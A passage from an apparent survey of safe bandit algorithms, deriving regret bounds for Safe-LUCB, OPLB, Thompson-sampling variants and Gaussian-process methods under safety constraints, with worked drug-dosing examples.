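Amani and colleagues could not easily prove such a bound for the optimistic actions, because each action depends on the outcomes of earlier ones and the actions may all point in nearly the same direction.

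### Splitting the regret of each round

Write U_t = −μ̃_tᵀx_t for the reward that the learner predicts under its optimistic parameter. After the exploration phase, the regret of a round is

f(x⋆) − f(x_t) = [ f(x⋆) − U_t ] + [ U_t − f(x_t) ].

The difference U_t − f(x_t) is the estimation error: the learner expected U_t and the action is worth f(x_t). As in the unconstrained problem, it is at most 2β_t w_t(x_t), and the limit on the sum of squared widths bounds the total by

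2β_T √( 2d(T − T′) log( 2TL² / (d(λ₋T′ + 2λ)) ) ),

which is Õ(d√T).

The difference f(x⋆) − U_t is the regret of safety. It can be positive only when x⋆ lies outside P_t.

### Bounding the regret of safety

To find an action that is certainly in P_t and almost as good as x⋆, the proof shrinks x⋆ towards the origin until it is certainly safe.

How far one must shrink depends on the estimate μ̂_t, which changes from run to run. Amani and colleagues remove this dependence by enlarging the confidence set. If μ is in C_t, every other parameter in C_t lies within distance 2β_t of μ, measured in the same weighted norm. Any available action x that satisfies

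μᵀBx + 2β_t w_t(Bx) ≤ c

is therefore in P_t. This condition involves the true μ, and under the true μ the action x⋆ is known to satisfy the limit.

Now take z = αx⋆ with α between 0 and 1. The learner can choose z as far as availability goes, since D₀ is convex and contains both the origin and x⋆. Both terms on the left-hand side of the condition shrink in proportion to α, so z satisfies it if

α · ( μᵀBx⋆ + 2β_t w_t(Bx⋆) ) ≤ c.

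Because μᵀBx⋆ ≤ c, it is enough to choose

α = c / ( c + 2β_t w_t(Bx⋆) ).

With this choice z lies in P_t. The pair of z and the true μ was thus among the learner's options, and the pair it chose has at least as high a predicted reward:

U_t ≥ f(z) = αf(x⋆).

The regret of safety in the round is at most (1 − α)f(x⋆). Rewards are at most 1, so this is at most

1 − α = 2β_t w_t(Bx⋆) / ( c + 2β_t w_t(Bx⋆) ) ≤ (2β_t/c) · w_t(Bx⋆).

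The learner therefore loses at most a constant times its uncertainty about how safe the best action is. In the earlier example, where β_t w_t(Bx⋆) = 0.5 and c = 1, the pessimistic set allowed 0.67 of a full dose of drug B, but the proof uses only 1/(1 + 2 · 0.5) = 0.5. The proof's dose is smaller because it must also cover the case in which the estimate is too high by 0.5.

The exploration phase supplies the last step. The vector Bx⋆ has length at most ‖B‖L, where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. With the bound on widths above,

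(2β_t/c) · w_t(Bx⋆) ≤ 2√2 ‖B‖Lβ_T / ( c √(λ₋T′ + 2λ) ).

After T′ exploratory rounds, the regret of safety per round is thus of order 1/√T′.

### How long to explore

An exploratory round costs at most 2, the largest possible difference between two rewards. Adding up the two phases gives the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

2T′ + (total estimation error) + 2√2 ‖B‖Lβ_T (T − T′) / ( c √(λ₋T′ + 2λ) ).

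A longer exploration phase costs more itself but reduces the loss in every later round. To find the best length, leave out the estimation error, which is only of order √T, and collect the constants in C = 2√2 ‖B‖Lβ_T/(c√λ₋). What remains is at most

2T′ + CT/√T′.

Setting the derivative with respect to T′ to zero gives 2 = CT/(2T′^(3/2)), or

T′ = (CT/4)^(2/3).

At this length CT equals 4T′^(3/2), so the regret of safety adds 4T′ to the 2T′ from exploration, for a total of 6T′ = 6(CT/4)^(2/3). The radius β_T grows slowly with T, and including it gives the published bound of O(T^(2/3) log T).

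Suppose a trial has T = 1,000,000 patients and C = 4. The best exploration phase has T′ = 10,000 patients and contributes at most 20,000 to the regret. The later patients contribute at most 4 · 1,000,000/100 = 40,000, for a total of 60,000, whereas √T is 1,000. Part of that difference comes from constants, which a bound of order √T also has. The change of exponent alone accounts for a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 here and grows with T.

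The exponent comes from balancing the two losses. With T′ = T^p, exploration adds regret of order T^p, and the regret of safety is of order T^(1 − p/2). Increasing p raises the first and lowers the second, and they are equal at p = 2/3.

The constant C can be large when the limit is strict. Amani and colleagues suggest drawing exploratory actions with ‖Bx‖ exactly equal to a fixed value, which can be as high as c/S if all such actions are available. Then λ₋ = c²/(dS²‖B‖²), and

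C = 2√2 √d LS‖B‖²β_T/c².

Halving c therefore quadruples C and multiplies the regret bound by about 2.5. A stricter limit raises the bound in two ways. The learner must shrink x⋆ by a larger fraction for the same uncertainty, and it must explore with smaller actions, whose effects are harder to distinguish from noise.

### When the best safe action lies below the limit

A positive safety gap Δ = c − μᵀBx⋆ leaves room for uncertainty. By the condition used in the proof, x⋆ itself belongs to P_t as soon as

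2β_t w_t(Bx⋆) ≤ Δ.

There is then no need to shrink it, and the regret of safety is zero or negative. Inserting the bound on widths shows that this holds in all later rounds if the exploration phase has at least

T_Δ = 8L²‖B‖²β_T²/(λ₋Δ²) − 2λ/λ₋

rounds, provided that it is also long enough for the eigenvalue bound. For a fixed Δ, this length grows only like log T. The rest of the regret is estimation error, and the total is Õ(√T), the same rate as without a safety constraint.

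Amani and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the logarithm in T_Δ. If the learner intersects each confidence set with all earlier ones, the pessimistic set never shrinks. Once x⋆ enters this set, it stays there, so the learner needs to explore only until then, which takes a number of rounds that does not depend on T.

The learner must know Δ, or at least a positive lower bound on it, to choose this length. T_Δ is roughly (cC/Δ)². With c = 1 and C = 4, as in the trial with a million patients, a gap of 0.5 requires about 64 exploratory patients, a gap of 0.1 about 1,600, and a gap of 0.01 about 160,000. The regret from exploring for that long could reach 320,000, far more than the general bound of 60,000. The two bounds are equal at a gap of about 0.023.

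Constants aside, exploring until x⋆ is in the pessimistic set costs 1/Δ², and the general bound is T^(2/3). They meet at

Δ = T^(−1/3),

which is 0.01 for a million rounds. Below this value, the learner does better to accept that x⋆ may remain outside the pessimistic set. There is also an intermediate range. When Δ lies between T^(−1/3) and T^(−1/4), the cost of exploration 1/Δ² is above √T but below T^(2/3). The Õ(√T) result therefore describes a fixed gap and a long enough run.

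If the set of actions is convex and the gap Δ is positive, x⋆ is the best action even without the constraint. Suppose some action x in D₀, safe or not, had a higher reward than x⋆. Because rewards are linear, moving from x⋆ towards x would raise the reward, and a small enough step would stay within the limit because Δ > 0. Then x⋆ would not be the best safe action. The learner still has to discover that x⋆ is safe, but whenever the limit rules out better actions, the constraint is tight and only the T^(2/3) bound applies.

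This argument fails for a finite list of actions, such as fixed dose levels. The best safe level may be well below the limit, while the next level works better but is above it. Amani and colleagues extend the Õ(√T) result to finite lists that may change from round to round, provided that at least one action is certainly safe in every round and the gap stays positive. They do not extend the T^(2/3) bound, because its proof requires the shrunken action αx⋆ to be available. If the best dose level were exactly on the limit, it would usually stay outside the pessimistic set, and the next-best safe level might be worse by a fixed amount for every patient.

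### Estimating the safety gap with GSLUCB

A learner that does not know the gap Δ can always explore for T₀ = (CT/4)^(2/3) rounds, but this may be far too long. Amani and colleagues therefore propose a variant, GSLUCB, which estimates Δ while it explores.

GSLUCB initially plans to explore for T₀ rounds. After each exploratory action, it computes Δ_t, which is a lower bound on the true gap with high probability. Each parameter v in the confidence set implies a best safe action and a distance by which that action falls below the limit. Δ_t is the smallest of these distances. If Δ_t is positive, GSLUCB changes the planned length to what a gap of Δ_t requires. It stops exploring once it has completed the planned number of rounds, and after T₀ rounds at the latest.

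Δ_t is hard to compute in general because it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every plausible parameter. Amani and colleagues give a practical method for a finite list of actions. For each action, they consider the plausible parameters under which it is safe and at least as good as every action that is certain to be safe. They find the action's smallest distance from the limit across these parameters, then take the smallest of these distances across all actions.

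They do not prove a separate regret bound for GSLUCB, but they state that its worst-case regret matches that of Safe-LUCB with Δ = 0. GSLUCB cannot help when the constraint is tight, because the gap is then zero and a valid lower bound on it is never positive.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Amani and colleagues questioned how practical the exploration lengths are, because they depend on λ₋ and Δ, which may be hard to compute. The reviewer also noted that the algorithm needs bounds on the unknown vector, the actions and the noise. If S, the bound on the unknown vector, is too small, the confidence guarantee fails and "certainly safe" actions may be unsafe, while too large a value shrinks D_w and makes exploration take longer.

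### The simulations

Choosing the optimistic pair exactly is a non-convex problem. For their simulations, Amani and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid C_t with a slightly larger region that has flat sides and 2d corners. The best parameter always lies at one of the corners, so the learner only has to solve 2d convex problems per round. The larger region still contains μ with high probability, but it adds a factor of √d to the regret bound.

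One simulation compared three ways of setting the exploration length: Safe-LUCB with the true gap, Safe-LUCB with an assumed gap of zero, and GSLUCB. Each problem had 15 four-dimensional actions, five of them certainly safe. Over 100,000 rounds, averaged over 20 random problems, GSLUCB had much lower regret than Safe-LUCB with an assumed gap of zero, and came close to Safe-LUCB with the true gap. Every problem had a positive gap, so the simulation does not test the T^(2/3) bound when the gap is zero, which is the case for which Amani and colleagues needed it.

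Another simulation tested whether exploration is necessary at all. The actions filled the square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the parameters were

μ = (0.9, 0.044), B = [0.6, 1.8; 1.8, 0.4], c = 0.9.

The best safe action, x⋆, is the corner (−1, −1), with reward 0.944. Its constraint value is about −2.26, so the safety gap is about 3.16, more than three times the limit. With 1,054 exploratory rounds, the pessimistic set contained x⋆ from the start of the optimistic phase. Without exploration, x⋆ was still outside the set after 50,000 rounds, and the average regret over 100,000 rounds was much higher.

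Even a very safe action can remain off limits if the learner never collects the data that would show it is safe. This probably happens because of the shape of the initial safe set. Before any data arrive, the actions known to be safe extend furthest along the diagonal through (−1, 1) and least far along the diagonal through (−1, −1). The first optimistic action lies along the longer diagonal, where measurements provide almost no information about the safety of (−1, −1). The learner can then keep choosing actions that earn a good reward without testing the direction it needs to test.

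This was a single problem, but Moradipari and colleagues report the same weakness in a comparison of algorithms on 30 random problems in which the learner also observed the constraint. Restricting optimism to the pessimistic set, without an exploration phase, generally led to poor regret.

The parameters of this simulation also show how weak the general bound can be at moderate T. If S = 1 and exploratory actions satisfy ‖Bx‖ = c/S, the constant C is about 58. A learner that did not know the gap would explore for about 13,000 of the 100,000 rounds, and the bound on its regret would be roughly 75,000. Playing the origin in every round, which earns nothing and requires no learning, would give a regret of 94,400.

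### The same exponent without a safety constraint

A much simpler algorithm also has regret of order T^(2/3). Explore-then-commit, or "explore-first", tries every action a fixed number of times and then plays the one with the best average for the rest of the run. Suppose a doctor compares two treatments, both known to be safe, and gives each to N patients. Exploration adds regret on the order of N. The averages are accurate to about 1/√N, so committing to the wrong treatment can add about 1/√N of regret for each of up to T later patients. The total, N + T/√N, is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) obtains Õ(T^(2/3)) from the same calculation in a linear problem.

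Explore-then-commit algorithms cannot improve on this exponent. Even with only two actions, an algorithm that ignores the rewards while exploring and uses only the exploratory data afterwards has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets the proof as an exercise. This lower bound applies only to algorithms of this kind. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains that algorithms that adapt their exploration to what they observe do better, and several achieve optimal regret bounds.

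Safe-LUCB continues to update its estimate and its pessimistic set after the exploration phase, so it is not quite an explore-then-commit algorithm, and the lower bound from the exercise does not apply to it. However, the proof of the T^(2/3) bound handles the regret of safety in the same way as explore-then-commit, using only the T′ random actions from the exploration phase to bound w_t(Bx⋆). If the later optimistic actions also reduce the uncertainty about x⋆, the true regret may be well below the bound.

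The exponent could therefore come from the safety constraint itself, the missing constraint feedback, the fixed exploration phase, or the proof. Moradipari and colleagues soon found a special case in which safety is not the cause. When the constraint caps the expected reward, every observed reward also measures the constraint, and they prove Õ(√T) regret even if the constraint is tight. They prove the same rate for learners that observe a separate constraint.

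Amani and colleagues claimed only an upper bound. They described Δ = 0 as the worst case for their analysis and left open whether any algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) there. They could cite only a lower bound of order √T, from the problem without safety constraints. Their results therefore left the best achievable regret between √T and T^(2/3) for a tight constraint that the learner never observes.

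## How observing the constraint restores the √T rate, from 2019

The case of a single drug shows why constraint feedback allows Õ(√T) regret even when the constraint is tight.

### One drug

Suppose a doctor chooses a dose x between 0 and 1 for each patient. The reward is θx with θ > 0, the expected toxicity is ax, and every dose must satisfy ax ≤ b. After giving patient t the dose x_t, the doctor observes the toxicity ax_t plus noise. The doctor knows from the start that a is at most S, so the dose b/S is safe. If a > b, the best safe dose is x⋆ = b/a, at which the expected toxicity is exactly b.

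More of the drug is always better, so the doctor gives the largest dose that is certainly safe:

x_t = b/a_t⁺, where a_t⁺ = min( S, â_t + β_t/√V_t ) and V_t = λ + Σ_{k<t} x_k².

Here a_t⁺ is the highest plausible toxicity per unit of dose. As long as the confidence interval contains a, this value lies between a and a + 2β_t/√V_t. The loss in round t is therefore

θb/a − θb/a_t⁺ = θb(a_t⁺ − a)/(a·a_t⁺) ≤ 2θbβ_t/(a²√V_t).

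No dose is ever smaller than b/S, so V_t is at least (t − 1)b²/S², and from the second patient on the loss is at most

2θSβ_t / (a²√(t − 1)).

The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, so the regret excluding the first patient is at most 4θSβ_T√T/a², which is Õ(√T).

For example, if a = 2, b = 1 and θ = 1, the best safe dose is 0.5. Suppose the estimate of a is exactly right, and after 100 patients the doctor knows a to within 0.2. The next dose is 1/2.2, about 0.455, and the loss is 0.045. After 400 patients the uncertainty has roughly halved to 0.1, so the dose is 0.476 and the loss is 0.024.

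The doctor needs no exploration phase because every cautious dose also provides a measurement of toxicity, and the measurements improve as the doses rise. In the proof for Safe-LUCB, by contrast, only the exploratory rounds reduce the uncertainty about safety, and each adds a fixed amount of regret.

### Two drugs and a wider reward bonus

With two drugs, the doctor must also decide which drug to learn about. In the running example, drug B is twice as effective as drug A. Suppose the pessimistic set allows 0.91 of a full dose of A but only 0.3 of a full dose of B. That dose of B earns 0.6, less than the 0.91 from A. Unless the bonus for B's uncertain efficacy makes up the difference, the doctor keeps giving A and learns nothing more about B's toxicity.

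Pacchiano and colleagues solve this problem by enlarging the reward bonus. Their algorithm, OPLB (optimistic pessimistic linear bandit), picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. It multiplies the bonus in the optimistic reward by a factor κ > 1 but leaves the penalty in the pessimistic cost at its usual size.

The learner knows a safe action x₀ and its expected cost b − s, where b is the limit and s is the slack. Expected rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The available actions may change from round to round, as long as they always include x₀. The constraint applies to the policy's expected cost, so a single action that the policy draws may exceed the limit.

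The proof must show that the learner's optimistic prediction is at least r⋆, the expected reward of the best safe policy π⋆. If π⋆ is in the pessimistic set, this follows from ordinary optimism. Otherwise, let e be the uncertainty about the cost of π⋆, meaning β_t times the width of its average action. The true cost of π⋆ is at most b. The estimate may be too high by up to e, and the penalty adds another e, so the pessimistic cost is at most b + 2e.

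Now mix π⋆ with the safe action: follow π⋆ with probability η and play x₀ otherwise. Since the learner knows the cost of x₀ exactly, the pessimistic cost of the mixture is at most

(1 − η)(b − s) + η(b + 2e) = b − s + η(s + 2e).

This is within the limit if η is at most

s / (s + 2e).

With a slack of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.5, for instance, the learner can certainly follow π⋆ half of the time.

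The mixture's true reward is at least ηr⋆, because x₀ has no negative reward. The same actions provide the data on rewards and on costs, so the uncertainty about the mixture's reward is at least ηe. The estimated reward may be too low by the whole of the uncertainty, which cancels one unit of the bonus and leaves κ − 1. The optimistic reward of the mixture is therefore at least

ηr⋆ + (κ − 1)ηe = s( r⋆ + (κ − 1)e ) / (s + 2e).

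This is at least r⋆ whenever s(κ − 1)e ≥ 2er⋆. The uncertainty e appears on both sides and cancels. Since r⋆ is at most 1, it is enough to choose

κ = 1 + 2/s = (2 + s)/s.

The mixture is one of the learner's options, so the policy the learner picks also has an optimistic reward of at least r⋆. The same κ works in every round, however uncertain the learner is about the constraint.

In the running example, suppose the efficacies are halved, so that a full dose of B earns 1. The slack is 1, so κ = 3. If the uncertainty about both the toxicity and the efficacy of B is 0.5 per full dose, half a dose is certainly safe and earns 0.5. The uncertainty about its reward is 0.25, so its optimistic value is at least 0.5 + 2 · 0.25 = 1. This equals the reward of a full dose, so the wider bonus exactly compensates for the half that the doctor cannot yet give.

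The rest of the proof is the same as without a safety constraint. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, and with L as the maximum length of an action, the regret of OPLB is at most

(κ + 1)β_T √( 2dT log(1 + TL²/λ) ) + 2L(κ + 1)β_T √( 2T log(1/δ)/λ ).

The second term accounts for the random draw of an action from the policy and lacks the factor √d. The total is Õ(d√T/s). Safety still reduces the learner's reward, but the proof now treats this loss as an over-optimistic prediction, and such predictions become rarer as data accumulate.

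If the set of actions is convex, the learner can play the policy's average action instead of drawing one at random. The average action has the same expected reward and cost, so every action played satisfies the limit, and the second term disappears. With a finite list of actions, such as fixed dose levels, the learner can't do this and instead randomises between the safe action and a better one to make up for the missing intermediate doses.

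### The cost of a small slack

Without widening, κ would be 1 and the factor κ + 1 would be 2. Widening the bonus therefore multiplies the regret bound by

(κ + 1)/2 = 1 + 1/s.

A slack of 0.5 multiplies the regret bound by 3, and a slack of 0.1 multiplies it by 11. Because the average loss falls like 1/√T, guaranteeing the same average loss takes 9 times as many rounds with a slack of 0.5 and 121 times as many with a slack of 0.1. These figures apply to the guarantee, and the actual regret may be much smaller. However, Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound for a finite number of actions, which shows that some dependence on the slack is unavoidable.

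The factor 1 + 1/s does not depend on T, so for a fixed slack, OPLB's regret bound becomes far better than one of order T^(2/3) as T grows.

If the learner knows that x₀ is safe but not how safe it is, it first plays x₀ repeatedly to estimate the slack, s. Pacchiano and colleagues show that between 8 log(1/δ)/s² and 32 log(1/δ)/s² rounds are enough to estimate it within a factor of two. They set δ = 1/T² for this step. In a run of a million rounds, a slack of 0.5 then requires between about 900 and 3,500 rounds, and a slack of 0.1 between about 22,000 and 88,000. This is a kind of exploration phase, but for a fixed slack its length grows only like log T.

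For a list of K separate actions, a simpler version of the algorithm, OPB, has regret of order Õ(√(KT)/s). Applying the linear bound to the same problem would give K in place of √K. OPB is also easy to compute, because the linear programme it solves in each round has a solution that mixes at most two actions, so it can check every single action and every pair. Pacchiano and colleagues tested it on four actions with expected rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and expected costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The known safe action had an expected cost of 0, so its slack equalled the limit. As they lowered the limit to 0.2, the regret rose, although the last action remained the best throughout. The experiment used only this problem, with ten runs for each limit.

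### Why the argument needs constraint feedback

Pacchiano and colleagues note that OPLB does not immediately give Õ(√T) regret in the setting of Safe-LUCB, except in special cases. They do not explain why, but their proof suggests a reason. The uncertainty e cancels because the reward bonus and the safety penalty depend on the width of the same vector. In Safe-LUCB's problem, the bonus for x⋆ depends on w_t(x⋆) and the penalty on w_t(Bx⋆), where B is the matrix that links the constraint to the reward. Repeating the calculation with the empty action as x₀ shows that optimism would require

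κ ≥ 1 + (2r⋆/c) · w_t(Bx⋆)/w_t(x⋆),

where c is the limit.

The ratio of the two widths can grow without bound. Suppose B rotates every vector by a right angle, x⋆ = (1, 0) and λ = 1. After the learner has played (1, 0) 9,999 times, the width of x⋆ is 0.01. The vector Bx⋆ points along the other axis, so its width is still 1. The bonus would have to grow by a factor of about 100 here, and by about √T over T rounds. Multiplying a √T bound by √T gives a bound linear in T, which is useless.

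Some matrices B cause no such problem. In the two-drug version of Safe-LUCB's setting, toxicity was a known fraction of efficacy for each drug, and the best safe action was a full dose of drug B. For this action, Bx⋆ lies along the same line as x⋆ and is half as long, so its width is always half that of x⋆ and a fixed κ is enough. This method of proof fails when B turns x⋆ towards a direction that the learner rarely plays, but a different algorithm might still achieve Õ(√T).

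### Thompson sampling

OPLB was not the first algorithm to reach the √T rate with constraint feedback. Moradipari and colleagues had done so in 2019 with Safe-LTS, a safe version of Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling replaces the deliberate optimism of the earlier algorithms with chance: in each round, the learner draws a random parameter from around its estimate and plays the action that would be best if this parameter were true. Safe-LTS draws

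θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ξ_t,

where ξ_t is a random vector, and plays the best action for θ̃_t within the pessimistic set. For this it only has to solve one convex problem per round, whereas exact optimism requires a hard joint search over actions and parameters.

The learner does not need to be optimistic in every round, but it must be optimistic often enough. Early on, the pessimistic set contains only small actions, so θ̃_t has to be longer than θ to make any of them look as good as x⋆. Moradipari and colleagues therefore require larger noise than ordinary Thompson sampling uses. For every vector u of length 1,

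uᵀξ_t ≥ 1 + 2LS/b

must hold with at least some fixed probability p > 0, where L limits the length of actions and S that of the unknown parameters. A vector of independent standard normal variables, multiplied by 1 + 2LS/b, satisfies this with p of about 0.16.

This is the same widening as in OPLB. The known safe action is the origin, so the slack is s = b, and LS is the highest reward any action could have. If LS = 1, the noise grows by a factor of 1 + 2/s, which is 21 for a slack of 0.1. Without this widening, the draws would practically never be optimistic enough, because a standard normal variable almost never exceeds 21.

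The regret of Safe-LTS is Õ(d^(3/2)√T). This is the same order as for linear Thompson sampling without a safety constraint, so the extra factor of √d compared with OPLB comes from the random sampling. The noise must be large enough in whichever direction the learner needs it, so its total length grows like √d. The model is also less general than OPLB's, because the action set must be convex, contain the origin and stay the same in every round. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the safety proof also requires the set to contain a small ball around the origin.

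*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) extends the random sampling to the constraints. The problem has m unknown linear constraints, and the learner observes a noisy value of each one after every action. The action set is convex, and the actions and parameters have length at most 1. The learner knows one action with positive slack but does not need to know the size of that slack.

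In each round, their algorithm S-COLTS draws one noise vector, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from the estimate of every constraint. It solves the resulting linear programme, then moves the solution towards the known safe action until the result is certainly safe. This last step, taken from the ROFUL algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, keeps at least a share s/(s + M) of the proposed action, where M bounds the uncertainty about that action's constraints. OPLB's proof mixes actions using the same share, but S-COLTS does the mixing as it runs.

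Using the same noise vector for the reward and all m constraints makes optimism more likely, because a single draw can make x⋆ look both better than it is and safe under every constraint. If each constraint had its own noise, each would have a separate chance of ruling out the good actions. In simple experiments with separate noise, Gangrade and Saligrama found that useful draws became rarer as m increased. With shared noise, the regret bound depends on m only logarithmically.

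S-COLTS has regret of order

( 1 + (f(x⋆) − f(x₀))/s ) · Õ(d^(3/2)√T).

The factor in front of √T depends on the known safe action's reward as well as its slack. In the two-drug example, the empty dose earns 2 less than the best safe action and has a slack of 1, so the ratio of lost reward to slack is 2. Half a dose of B earns 1 less and has a slack of 0.5, so its ratio is also 2. Half a dose of A has the same slack as half a dose of B but earns 1.5 less than the best safe action, so its ratio is 3. Changing the units of dose or reward would change these ratios but not their order. OPLB's factor 1 + 1/s is cruder because it depends only on slack. It is larger for half a dose of B than for the empty dose because the slack is smaller, and it doesn't account for the half dose's higher reward.

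Gangrade and Saligrama give a typical regret bound of Õ(d√T/s) for methods that never violate the constraint, provided that the known safe action is worse than the best one by a fixed amount. They count OPLB and the method in a 2024 paper by Pacchiano and others among these methods. In practice, these methods need an approximation like the one Amani and colleagues used in their simulations, which adds a factor of √d and brings the bound to the same order as for Safe-LTS and S-COLTS. The advantage of S-COLTS is therefore speed, because its main step needs only linear constraints, while Safe-LTS has to handle the curved boundary of the pessimistic set.

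### A minimum reward in every round

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) constrains the reward itself, as SafeOpt does. The expected reward of every action must be at least a threshold h with high probability, so every reward the learner observes also provides information about the constraint. The learner knows a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b₀, which is higher than h. In a clinical trial, the baseline could be the best treatment so far, and the difference b₀ − h is the most a patient may lose by taking part.

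The SEGE algorithm explores by mixing a known safe action with a small amount of a random one. If the baseline earns 1, the safety threshold is 0.9 and the random action might earn nothing, the random action can make up at most a tenth of the mixture. As SEGE gathers data, it finds safe actions that are better than the baseline and uses those in the mixture instead. In other rounds, it plays the action with the highest estimated reward, without an exploration bonus, if that action is certainly safe.

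SEGE has expected regret O(√T log T), even though it separates exploring from exploiting, which led to T^(2/3) for explore-then-commit. One likely reason is the shape of the action set, which Khezeli and Bitar assume to be an ellipsoid. On a smoothly curved boundary, a small error in the estimated parameter moves the chosen action slightly along the boundary from the best one, and the lost reward is proportional to the square of the error. After N exploratory rounds the squared error is of order 1/N, so the total loss is about N + T/N, which is smallest when N is about √T.

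The constraint is also easier to satisfy than the two-drug limit. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it exceeds the threshold by at least b₀ − h. The learner knows this lower bound on the safety gap from the start, and the constraint is never tight at the best action. Safe-LUCB also has Õ(√T) regret under this condition, without constraint feedback. Khezeli and Bitar's result therefore does not show what feedback achieves when the best safe action lies exactly on the limit.

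### Limits on errors and on individual outcomes

Researchers have since applied the same combination of caution and feedback to other kinds of constraint. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, consider a hospital that must classify each arriving patient as healthy or sick. It can pay for a test that reveals the answer or predict it from the patient's features. The limit is cumulative rather than round-wise: with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong classifications so far must stay below α at all times.

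Regret in this problem is the number of extra tests compared with a hospital that knows the disease model and the distribution of patients. The informed hospital tests the fraction p* of patients whose condition is hardest to predict. The algorithm, SCOUT, estimates the same rule but widens the range of cases it treats as uncertain to allow for errors in its estimates, so with high probability it tests every patient the informed hospital would test.

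As in the one-drug example, caution produces the data that make it unnecessary. SCOUT collects at least about p*t test results by round t, so its estimates are accurate to about 1/√t. The range of patients whom it tests unnecessarily shrinks at the same rate, and the number of extra tests is of order √T. The full bound of Baharav and colleagues is a constant plus a multiple of

√( dT log(T/δ) / (p*λ₀) ),

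where λ₀ measures how well the tested patients cover the least common direction of the feature space. For features spread evenly over a sphere, λ₀ is of order 1/d and the rate is Õ(d√T).

The bound assumes that p* is positive and that the density of patients' features is neither zero nor unlimited anywhere in the unit ball. It also assumes a logistic model whose parameter has length 1. Under that model, even the easiest patient's more likely diagnosis is correct with a probability of at most 73%, so each prediction is wrong at least 27% of the time. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the informed hospital would have to test at least 81% of its patients. In simulations with two and eight features, SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit, approached it gradually and never exceeded it. The informed rule often exceeded the limit because it satisfies it only on average.

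A doctor may also want to limit each patient's actual toxicity, which can be well above the expected toxicity of the dose. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, require the observed cost in each round to stay within the limit b with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner sees a vector X_t of patient features and chooses a single dose x_t between 0 and 1. The observed toxicity is

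φ(x_t) · (aᵀX_t + η_t),

where φ is a known increasing function with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. The reward has the same form. If the noise η_t has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ, a dose is safe enough when

φ(x_t) · ( aᵀX_t + ρ√(2 log(1/δ)) ) ≤ b.

The algorithm applies this condition with the highest plausible value of aᵀX_t. If the optimistic reward is positive, the algorithm gives the largest dose that satisfies the condition, as in the one-drug example. Otherwise it gives none. The reward lost through caution is at most proportional to the uncertainty about the patient's toxicity, divided by b. The regret is Õ(d√T), where d is now the number of patient features. Patients may arrive in any order. The learner needs no information about a safe dose, because a zero dose always has zero toxicity.

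The noise in this model shrinks in proportion to the dose. Dividing the observed toxicity by φ(x_t) gives aᵀX_t plus noise of the same size for every positive dose, so a tiny dose is as informative as a full one. This makes learning easier than in the one-drug example, where small doses give less precise measurements. Assuming that the noise shrinks this way is a strong assumption, since ordinary measurement error does not shrink with the dose and could hide the effects of a very small dose.

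Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that constrains only the expected cost, in synthetic experiments with cost limits from 0.1 to 1. The observed cost exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds under the expected-cost algorithm and in about 0.02% under theirs. The difference mainly reflects the constraints, because the expected-cost algorithm is not designed to control individual outcomes. They also ran a test using data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. This test does not check whether the linear model is accurate, because they fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated the result as the truth.

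The guarantee of 1 − δ applies to each round separately. With δ = 0.01, an average of up to ten in a thousand patients could exceed the limit. To protect all thousand at once with 99% probability, the doctor could replace δ by δ/1,000. Suppose a full dose has an expected toxicity of 1, the limit is also 1, ρ = 0.1 and φ(x) = x. Even a doctor who knows a could then give only 0.77 of a full dose under the per-patient guarantee, and 0.68 under the guarantee for the whole trial. The regret does not include this lost reward, because it is measured against the best dose that satisfies the same rule.

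## Regret bounds for safe Gaussian-process optimisation, from 2020

Unlike a linear model, a Gaussian process generally does not let the learner extrapolate from small doses to large ones, because a measurement gives information mainly about nearby actions. A regret bound therefore needs a further assumption about the constraint. Amani and colleagues assume that the learner starts with enough safe actions to learn the constraint everywhere. Losalka and Scarlett assume that toxicity rises with at least one of the doses.

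### SGP-UCB and its seed set

SGP-UCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, extends Safe-LUCB to Gaussian processes. It works on a finite set D₀ of actions. The reward f and the constraint function g are random draws from Gaussian processes with known kernels, and the learner observes a noisy value of each after every action. Every action must satisfy g(x_t) ≥ h. Because the functions are random draws, the radius grows only logarithmically:

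β_t² = 2 log( |D₀| t²π² / (3δ) ).

With 100 actions and δ = 0.01, β_t is about 8.7 even after a million rounds.

In the first phase, the algorithm plays T′ random actions from a seed set known to be safe. In the second, it runs GP-UCB within the pessimistic set, which contains the actions whose lower bound on g is at least h. Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm needs no Lipschitz constant.

The regret compares the learner with x_ε, the best action that satisfies g(x) ≥ h + ε, where ε > 0 is a margin that the user chooses. The lower confidence bound on g(x_ε) is at least

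h + ε − 2β_t σ_{g,t−1}(x_ε),

where σ_{g,t−1} is the posterior standard deviation of the constraint. The pessimistic set therefore contains x_ε as soon as 2β_t σ_{g,t−1}(x_ε) ≤ ε. The first phase has to achieve this for an action that the learner may never have tried.

It can do so when the constraint depends on finitely many features. Some kernels have the form k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), where φ(x) is a list of d_g numbers, called features, computed from the action. For the linear kernel, the features are the doses themselves. For two drugs and the quadratic kernel (xᵀx′ + 1)², there are six features: a constant, the two doses, their squares and their product. The constraint is linear in these features, so the eigenvalue argument from Safe-LUCB applies.

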